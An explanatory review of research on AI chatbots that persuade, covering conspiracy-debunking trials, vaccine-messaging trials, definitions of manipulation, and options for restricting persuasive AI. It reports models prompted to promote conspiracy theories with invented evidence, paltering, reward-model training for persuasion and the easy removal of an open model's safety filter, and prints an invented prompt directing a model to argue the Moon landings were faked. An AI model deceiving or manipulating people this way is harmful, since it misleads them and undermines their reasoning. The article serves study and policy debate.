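# AI persuasion for debunking and health messaging, and the case for restricting it

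## What is AI persuasion, and why can one system serve opposite ends?

AI persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions caused by an AI system arguing for a position. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. In experiments since 2024, short typed conversations with such chatbots have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and shifted their political opinions, and health researchers have tried them with parents who are deciding about a vaccine. The same chatbots can argue for a conspiracy theory, against a vaccine, or on behalf of a government that wants to stay in office. Whether policy can keep the useful applications and stop the rest depends a good deal on how a chatbot comes to take a side.

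### How a chatbot comes to take a side

A developer first trains a model on text, from which it learns grammar, many facts and most of the ways people argue. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further to answer questions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. These trained refusals, together with the filters that developers put around a model, are called guardrails.

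Developers can also post-train a model specifically to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried two methods on models that anyone can download. One taught the model to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had moved people in an earlier experiment. The other used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Imitation made no measurable difference, while the reward model added 2.3 percentage points to the shift in opinion.

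None of that is necessary, though. Many ordinary commercial models will take a side if the system prompt assigns one. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer, meaning whoever runs the service, writes before the conversation begins. Here is an invented one for debunking, that is, for arguing against a false belief:

> You are talking with an adult who suspects that NASA faked the Moon landings.
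> Persuade this person that the landings happened.
> Answer the reasons the person gives, use specific evidence, and stay courteous.

And here is one for promoting the theory:

> You are talking with an adult who suspects that NASA faked the Moon landings.
> Persuade this person that NASA faked the landings.
> Answer the reasons the person gives, use specific evidence, and stay courteous.

The two prompts differ only in the middle line. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where the debunking prompt was "identical but reversed the target". In most of their experiments, both prompts also allowed the model to invent evidence. This matters more when the model is promoting a conspiracy, because there is little true evidence that, for example, the Moon landing was faked. The compliance rate,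 which is the share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade in the direction its prompt assigned, varies a good deal between models.

Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a theory in their own words and gave the description to the model as the opening message, so its first reply already addressed the participant's reasons. Participants sent four or five messages on average, about 120 words in all, and received roughly 820 to 2,580 words in return, depending on the model.

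Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with a model moved opinion further than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model, by 41% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% with its GPT-4.5. Tailoring the conversation with personal information, such as the person's starting opinion and reasons, added less than half a point on average. Effects tended to be larger when the model made more checkable factual claims.

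### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion ranges from a doctor's explanation to a confidence trick. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation deceives people or exploits weaknesses in how they make decisions, instead of giving them reasons they could check. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is only one form of manipulation. A person can also manipulate a friend by playing on their guilt, without saying anything untrue.

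The same paper concedes that the division is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, but nagging and peer pressure are visible to their targets. Others define it as trickery, which covers Iago's deception of Othello but not nagging. A definition based on pressure includes nagging but leaves out trickery that involves no pressure.

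Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to put one of them first. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the more effective one is manipulation. The designer of a vaccine chatbot makes the same choice with every statistic.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a test that avoids questions about what goes on in a machine's "mind". A system persuades if it acts as though the claim it promotes is true, and deceives if it does not. An experimenter can check this by changing the facts the system receives and watching whether its behaviour changes. On this view, a system can deceive without lying. A chatbot with a fixed conclusion does poorly on this test, because the debunking prompt above still directs it to debunk a theory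 when given good evidence that the theory is correct. Arguably, then, even an accurate debunker falls short of honest persuasion unless its instructions allow the evidence to change its answer.

Whether a method is fair is therefore a separate question from whether its conclusion is true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls damage to a person's reasoning "process harm" and the bad belief or decision that may follow "outcome harm". A chatbot that used made-up stories to frighten people into a useful vaccination would cause process harm without outcome harm. European law focuses mainly on outcomes, since the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also recognise "lawful persuasion", which must be transparent and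 respect individual autonomy, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

### Dual use when the output is speech

A technology is dual-use when people can use the same capability to help or to harm. Software that searches for new drugs can also find new poisons. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish the two cases, because the wording is the same.

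This problem is worse for persuasion. Dangerous biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge that few people ask about. Wybitul estimates that a clumsy system demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Someone who designs a toxin must also make it. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) helps defenders as well as attackers, but a tester can run it to see whether it breaks in. A paragraph of argument can be about anything, and there is no comparable test for it.

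The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a participant doubts that the fires of 11 September 2001 could have melted the steel in the twin towers. The chatbot, instructed to debunk the conspiracy theory, agrees that jet fuel burns below the melting point of steel, then explains that steel loses about half its strength long before it melts. Without that explanation, the reply would support the conspiracy theory even though every word was accurate. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a filter that checks claims one at a time will not catch it. This is also why the report expects measures against manipulation to make chatbots less useful in education, emotional support and commerce, where people want them to explain, encourage and sell.

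Persuasion is easier to contain than a pathogen in one respect. A message has no effect until people read it, and reaching an audience often takes more resources than writing the message. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that a covert campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, so platforms can act against the accounts and leave the model alone.

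### How studies measure an effect

Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to have the persuasive conversation or not, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference can be attributed to the conversation. The comparison group often chats with the AI about something unrelated, in case chatting itself changes people's answers. Costello and colleagues left this group out because earlier experiments of the same design had found that it barely changed, and instead compared each person's belief before and after the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a set of studies with 10,101 people, had their comparison group read slanted information cards. Their results therefore measure the chatbot's effect beyond that of one-sided reading, which is a harder test than comparing it with an unrelated chat.

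Participants usually rate a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and researchers measure changes on that scale in belief points. If average belief falls from 80 to 64, the change is 16 points, or 20% of the starting level (16 divided by 80). The same 16-point fall from a starting level of 40 would be 40%, so percentages make an effect look larger when participants believed the claim less to begin with. If a comparison group drifted from 80 to 78 over the same period, the conversation accounts for 14 of the 16 points.

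A standardized effect is the change in people's ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those ratings spread. With a standard deviation of 20, a 16-point change is an effect of 0.8. Standardizing lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it can mislead. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points from an average of 55, a 22% drop and a standardized effect of 1.06. That effect looks very large, but the study admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, and the figures imply a standard deviation of about 11. Among people whose ratings spread more widely, with a standard deviation of 25, the same drop would give an effect of about 0.5.

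The reported effect also depends on which conversations analysts count and when they measure. Including conversations in which the model refused its instructions gives a better estimate of what a deployed system would do, while excluding them better shows what a system could do if it complied. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

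Beliefs, intentions and actions are also different things. Someone may accept that a vaccine is safe, plan to get it, and never book the appointment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who talked with an AI about either a real petition or a neutral topic and could then sign the petition under their own names. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were close to zero (0.05 and 0.18), though with only 15 and 8 versions to compare, a modest link is still possible. Stronger evidence that the two effects differ is that the instruction to supply facts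 about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while they increased signing mainly among people who already did.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments did not test anything as demanding as vaccination. Attitudes and actions do sometimes change together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points at changing attitudes and that its advantage extended to real charitable giving. Still, a fall in conspiracy belief is weak evidence about what people will do, and people who say they are willing to get vaccinated may not follow through.

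### Three kinds of control

Most proposals to restrict persuasive AI fall into three categories, based on distinctions that Anderljung and Hazell draw for AI misuse in general. A capability limit keeps a model from being highly persuasive for any user or purpose. A use restriction leaves the ability in place but forbids certain purposes, and is enforced through refusals, monitoring and account bans. An access control limits who may use a model or one of its versions, for instance to verified health agencies.

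All of these safeguards are much less effective with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Retraining can also add persuasive ability. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025 made a small downloadable model at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous summer.

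## How well do AI conversations correct conspiracy beliefs?

People who believe a conspiracy theory have a reputation for ignoring evidence against it. Many psychologists say this is because the belief meets a need, such as a wish for certainty or control, which facts cannot satisfy. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) offers a different explanation. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and each relies on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal tends to miss what convinces a particular person. A language model can answer that person's own evidence, whatever the theory. The researchers called their chatbot DebunkBot and opened a public version online.

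### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment, in January 2024, began with 1,055 Americans. Each described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only the roughly 72% who described a genuine conspiracy theory and leaned towards believing it.

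The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking conversation. The rest chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. For the debunking conversations, the system prompt contained the person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average, everyone rated their belief in their theory again.

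Belief fell by 21% in the debunking group and by 1% in the comparison group, a difference of 16.8 belief points. A second experiment, which began with 2,286 people and asked about conspiracy theories in less leading terms, produced a difference of 12.3 points. These results are usually summarized as a fall of "about 20%". In the first experiment, this meant a typical participant in the debunking group went from a little over 80 to the mid-60s and still thought the theory was more likely true than false. Only 27% of the debunking group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

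The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also worked on recent and heated subjects. Belief fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. People who trusted AI and public institutions changed their beliefs more than people who did not.

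The conversations also slightly reduced belief in theories they had not addressed. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, and their average belief in these fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the comparison group. Two months later, the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, debunking made people more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. It did not clearly change their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, but few had intended to do that.

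A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations covering 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model's effect on belief in true theories is less clear. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Belief did not fall significantly in these cases, and the result differed significantly from that for false theories. But there were so few of these cases that the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

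### Errors in the data

In June 2026 Science issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems in a paper while the journal is still evaluating them. Phelan's summary of the notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two faults. The published analysis did not screen participants the way the manuscript described, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Both faults made some of the reported figures hard to reproduce. After learning of the inconsistencies, the authors investigated, reported their findings to the journal and supplied a corrected analysis. By their account, the new results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. "None of the findings or conclusions will change," Costello told the website Retraction Watch, which covered the notice in *Science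 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The researchers updated their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with corrected data on 29 September 2026. The primary analyses now include 2,044 believers with complete ratings from before and after the conversation, whereas the original abstract counted 2,190. In the revised summary, belief still falls by about 20%, and the effect lasts two months and extends to other conspiracy theories. A companion archive holds corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials of the kind that accompany a formal correction, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign of a separate correction notice from Science. The more detailed numbers above, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original version, so the corrected values may differ slightly.

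Replication by other people is a better test than reanalysis by the authors. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is encouraging, but his remark didn't include sample sizes or effects. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun a paper's full analysis from the authors' data and code before publishing it. Doing so might well have caught these errors two years earlier.

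### Harder theories

Later trials used much the same method on theories that seemed likely to resist it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the debunker. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a team in the Netherlands and Germany that had no part in the original study, tested theories about COVID-19. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested theories that were only days old. They ran one experiment with 472 believers after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 after the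 activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025.

| Trial | Theories | Extra fall in belief compared with a neutral control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | Participant's choice | 16.8 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, second experiment | Participant's choice | 12.3 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic | 13.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 | 7.9 |
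| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Trump shooting | 7.0 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Kirk assassination | 7.5 |

The antisemitism result is surprisingly close to the original results, given how old these theories are and how closely they are tied to prejudice. The conversations were less effective with the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall. They did not improve attitudes towards Jews on average, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose 7.3 points more than in the control group.

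The effect also faded more than in 2024. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of a person's immediate change in belief remained a month later. How much the effect faded depends partly on how it is measured. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67 and then rose only to 70, so most of the drop remained, but belief in the control group drifted down over the same month and narrowed the gap. When the researchers compared the groups at follow-up, they still found an effect on antisemitic beliefs, but no longer found one on attitudes towards Jews among people who had started out unfavourable.

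Ballot and colleagues think that the 2024 study overstated how well the method works, because its participants could choose theories that hardly affected their lives. The most common choice was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, at 15%, while health theories made up about 8%. In Ballot and colleagues' own trial, 12% of participants went from belief to doubt, less than half the share in the first DebunkBot experiment. Their explanation fits the weaker results for people who considered their theory extremely important. It probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since belief in COVID-19 theories fell by more in the 2024 data than in their trial.

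The debunker, Google's Gemini, had little evidence to cite about the two shootings. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini argued less from facts than chatbots had with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what would change their minds, and recommended credible sources. More information was available after Kirk's death, and Gemini went back to arguing from facts.

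These experiments also included a group that read a list of 15 facts about the event, each with a citation. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list after the Trump shooting and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. The list alone had very little effect, so most of the benefit came from the conversation. In neither case did the conversation raise trust in the official explanation significantly more than the list did.

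The results for recent events are less certain. After the Trump shooting, 32 people dropped out of the debunking condition, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none in the group with the list. The effect held up when Costello and colleagues counted the dropouts as people whose minds had not changed. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, though, they could not rule out that the conversation was no better than the list. In 34 conversations about Kirk, the model also wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the event. Such errors could reinforce the beliefs of people who already suspect a cover-up.

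The spillover was less consistent too. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth about this incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, participants in the debunking group were no less conspiratorial than the others about an attack on a church in Michigan. Their belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to answer.

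### Why the conversations work

When a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, the cause might be its evidence, its patience, its flattering tone, or its being a machine with no obvious political side. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to try to separate some of these possibilities.

Most of the changes made little difference. Debunking still worked when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the model kept its answers short, and when it offered factual information but made no other attempt to persuade. The only version that had no effect was one in which the prompt told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly gave the model's rational, evidence-based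 approach as the reason.

Research on older methods has found similar results. The psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that examining the dates, timelines and numbers in a specific theory works better than encouraging scepticism in general, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Offering another explanation of the event also helps.

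In the Trump experiment, a model with few facts still lowered belief by 7 points, which slightly complicates the claim that the effect depends on evidence. Costello and colleagues suggest that the beliefs had not yet hardened and that there was just as little evidence for the theories. They did not randomly vary the model's strategy, so they cannot tell which of its arguments lowered belief. Even if persuasion relies on evidence, it can still promote false conclusions, since Costello and colleagues also got models to raise belief in conspiracy theories.

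It is less settled whether it matters that the debunker is a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o debunk the beliefs of 955 people, telling some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Among people who had named a conspiracy theory, belief fell by about 10 points, and what they were told made no significant difference. Many in the "expert" group did believe they were talking to a person, since 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Conversations about other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims, lowered belief by only 5 points.

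In contrast to the earlier study, Ballot and colleagues found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7 points when participants knew their partner was an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The prompt was worded the same way in both cases. Participants saw the partner they knew was an AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to think what they liked. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that they had grown warier of it in general since the earlier study.

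A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. These may have been the more suspicious participants, and removing them from only one group could make the human label look more effective than it was. The researchers checked for this and found that the excluded people differed from the rest in gender but not in age, education or initial belief, and that the gap remained after adjusting for gender. They did not report comparing general suspiciousness.

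The two studies agree on the main point, that being a machine does not make an AI more persuasive. It may make the AI less persuasive if it seems partisan or rude. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a model as politically biased. Those people found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. David Rand, who co-wrote many of these studies, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that in unpublished experiments, a condescending chatbot was somewhat less effective than a neutral one, but only when people knew it was an AI. People who thought they were talking to a condescending expert changed their minds just as much, though they were less interested in having the conversation.

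### Can the ratings be trusted?

In all of these trials, people rate their own beliefs minutes after a chatbot has argued with them. Some may lower their rating to be polite, or because they have guessed what the researchers want. Rabb and colleagues tried to test for this by telling a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving them any arguments against it. These participants also knew which answer the researchers would prefer, but the full conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this warning did.

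This reply answers much of the objection but not all of it, because a participant who has just spent several minutes with a courteous, well-informed partner may feel more pressure to concede something than one who has read a single line of disapproval. The follow-ups are better evidence, since politeness is unlikely to explain a lower rating given two months later in a survey with no chatbot. However, none of the trials described here tracked what people did afterwards, such as which accounts they actually unfollowed or what they told their friends.

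### Would believers talk to such a bot?

The trials paid people to take part, which may be the biggest gap between their results and practical use. People paid to complete a survey will usually read what the chatbot writes. Even so, only 1,997 of the 8,274 people Boissin and colleagues recruited finished the study, though many of the others may have left before the conversation began. In their 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to engage with a chatbot. They had not tested people who belong to conspiracy groups or attend their events.

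Data from the public website, debunkbot.com, give some idea of who visits without being paid. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that the site had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, helped by news coverage of the Science paper, but that the vast majority did not finish a conversation. About a third of users refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman points out that these suspicious people are the ones researchers would most like to study. Among those who gave their politics, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic and 11.5% were Republicans. More of them had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. By contrast, Costello and colleagues found that believers in theories about the Trump shooting were more likely to be Republicans or independents than Democrats.

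Of the visitors who did finish, 61% ended up less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. These numbers are hard to interpret because the website had no comparison group, some visitors were probably trolling, and others had never believed the theory they typed in. The most common pattern was to start and finish with a certainty of 100. Still, the 17% illustrate that average certainty can fall while some people become more certain. Rabb and colleagues worry that some believers will see the debunker as part of the conspiracy, and they propose telling people what the model's instructions are.

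Dollman also tried the bot, using the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its messages were long and friendly, like customer service, and Dollman suspected many believers would find them patronising. It kept responding to the points Dollman raised but gave its best evidence only when Dollman asked for it. A more serious problem is that the bot's prompt directed it to persuade the visitor that the belief was unsupported, although the origin of the virus is still in dispute. ChatGPT separately checked whether the visitor had described a conspiracy theory, but not whether the theory was false. In the antisemitism trial, the researchers could make sure that every theory was false because they chose the list in advance, a safeguard that a public bot lacks if it accepts any topic.

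An alternative is to put the debunker where people already are. The 2024 paper suggested showing tailored summaries to people who search for conspiracy theories, or having AI-run accounts reply to posts that spread them. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that by May 2026 the team had bots on the social network Bluesky that would assess a post when someone tagged them, and that versions for X and Facebook were on the way. A public reply can reach bystanders as well as the person who posted. But it lacks most of the conditions that made the experiments work, because the person who posted has not explained their reasons or agreed to a conversation, and may have an audience to impress. Rand gave no figures on whether the replies change anyone's mind.

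Prior beliefs may also make correction harder. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, found that people's existing beliefs were related to how reliable they judged an automated fact-checker to be after it had corrected them, especially when the researchers described the system as not very accurate. A believer who dislikes one correction may therefore discount the next one.

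People can also discuss a conspiracy theory with an ordinary chatbot, though it may push back less firmly. Rand thinks that commercial models usually give good information about conspiracy theories, but notes that they are also designed to produce answers users like, and it is unclear how often they will contradict someone. Rand advises anyone with a relative who believes a conspiracy theory to open debunkbot.com on a phone and try to get the relative to talk to it right then.

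## Has AI persuasion raised vaccination?

Several randomized trials have found that a chatbot increased vaccinations, or at least bookings. These chatbots mostly answered practical questions, found clinics and sent reminders, and did little arguing. Large language models instructed to persuade hesitant parents have had weaker results. The conversations make parents say they are more likely to vaccinate their children, but so do official leaflets, and there is little evidence so far that the persuasion itself leads to more vaccinations.

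Most of the recent trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. The vaccine is very effective, but only about 60% of American adolescents have had it. It is less politically divisive than the COVID-19 vaccine, so parents' answers are less likely to reflect party loyalty.

### Compared with no message

The largest trial of a persuasive chatbot, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025. They either had unvaccinated children of eligible age or had no children yet, and all rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the HPV vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued for it, to read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, the main US public health agency), or to chat with the same model about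 an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive conversation raised intention by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 points for daughters.

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a smaller trial of 180 vaccine-hesitant American parents, run in August and September 2025. Half read a short briefing on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and then talked with a language model that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that works through people's mixed feelings instead of lecturing them. The other half read and chatted about car seats. Intention to vaccinate rose by about one point more in the vaccine group, on a 1-to-7 scale, and the effect was about the same size in a separate follow-up sample of 66 people. Because the vaccine group got both the briefing and the conversation, the AI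 may have contributed only part of that increase.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, ran the most informative of these trials in March and April 2025. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure. On average, they put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. A quarter of the parents received no message, and a quarter read their own government's HPV material. The rest talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Half of this group got replies in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other half got replies limited to three conversational sentences.

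Immediately afterwards, both chatbots did better than no message, with standardized effects of 0.48 for the usual style and 0.33 for the short one. More parents dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 opened the survey but never gave a final rating, compared with 11 in the no-message group and 9 in the government-material group. Those who dropped out had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start. The main result held up under several ways of handling the missing answers, but a health agency would still want to know why people left.

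### Compared with an ordinary leaflet

Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of that trial, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." It is also the wrong comparison for judging what public health would lose under a restriction. If a government banned persuasive chatbots, health agencies would still have leaflets, letters and websites, so the loss would be only whatever chatbots add to these. For example, if a chatbot raises intention by 10 points and a leaflet raises it by 9, replacing the chatbot with the leaflet would lose 1 point, whereas replacing it with nothing would lose all 10.

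So far, the difference between the chatbot and the CDC brochure looks small. In the October 2025 trial, the brochure raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 8.0 points for sons and 5.5 for daughters. The chatbot raised it by about 2 points more for each, and neither lead was statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from the published p-values, the true lead could be as large as about 5 points, which could matter across millions of parents. The chatbot was also more likely than the brochure to produce very large changes, such as a rise of more than 30 points, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact, so it needs testing in a new trial.

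Sehgal and colleagues found no advantage for the chatbots. The government material had the largest immediate effect, at 0.53, or about 13.5 points according to the medical education site ReachMD. After 15 days, parents who had read it or talked with the short-style chatbot still had higher intentions than parents who had received no message. After 45 days, only the readers did, with an effect of 0.17. This suggests, but does not establish, that the effect of the government material lasts longer than that of the chatbots. The tests compared each group with the no-message group, and the trial recruited fewer people than planned, so it could have missed a small lasting effect of the chatbots.

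Sehgal and colleagues also discuss another American trial, in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a CDC brochure. Parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session. In their own trial, Sehgal and colleagues set the same minimum time for both.

*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccination with links to government websites. The 177 participants were adults in Hong Kong who had avoided the vaccine or had taken it only because of a mandate. Over five weeks, one group took online lessons and discussed them with the chatbot, while the other received the links by WhatsApp. Vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, did not fall significantly more in the chatbot group. That group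 reported being readier to get vaccinated and trusting the government more, and both effects were just over 0.5. However, the researchers removed what they call the top 30% of outliers before the analysis, which makes these secondary results harder to trust.

These results contrast with the conspiracy experiments, where a conversation lowered belief far more than a list of 15 facts. One possible explanation is that hesitant parents tend to worry about the same few things, which a leaflet can address, whereas believers in conspiracy theories each rely on different evidence. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, sorted 16,950 questions that Chinese parents had put to a chatbot, and found that 89% of the parents who used it had asked about safety and side effects. Warmth didn't seem to give chatbots an advantage either.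 Parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues rated the usual-style chatbot as more empathetic than the government material, yet more empathetic, personal exchanges were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate afterwards. Parents' own replies shaped those exchanges, so the empathy may not have been the cause.

The leaflets had one artificial advantage because people had to keep them on screen for at least three minutes. Neil Sehgal, the first author, told Penn Engineering it was unclear whether all hesitant parents would choose to spend that long on a CDC page. In *Understanding HPV vaccination communication needs of parents of Turkish and Moroccan origin*, parents in the Netherlands told researchers they wanted a dialogue, and several found the official letters and reminders coercive or frightening. A chatbot might do better than a leaflet with such parents. To test this, a trial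 would have to offer some parents a chatbot and others a leaflet, without requiring anyone to finish, and count everyone who received an offer.

AI can also help write vaccine messages. Research on this dates back to at least 2023, when Karinshak and colleagues examined how well a language model could write pro-vaccination messages. That same year, Altay and colleagues published one of the early studies of using AI against vaccine hesitancy. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) showed people pairs of vaccine messages, an original and a version reworked by ChatGPT. People rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more persuasive. Its longer messages generally scored better, so length may explain some of the advantage. The survey measured which message seemed more persuasive, not whether either one changed anyone's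 mind about a vaccine.

### Do more people get vaccinated?

In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, neither the chatbots nor the government material increased vaccination, which parents reported after 15 and 45 days. American parents were also no more likely to click on a link to book an appointment. Forty-five days may be too short, since HPV vaccination often involves booking a visit to a paediatrician, and the trial had too few participants to detect a small increase. Even so, it is the most direct test of whether a persuasive language model gets more children vaccinated than official material does, and it found no evidence of that.

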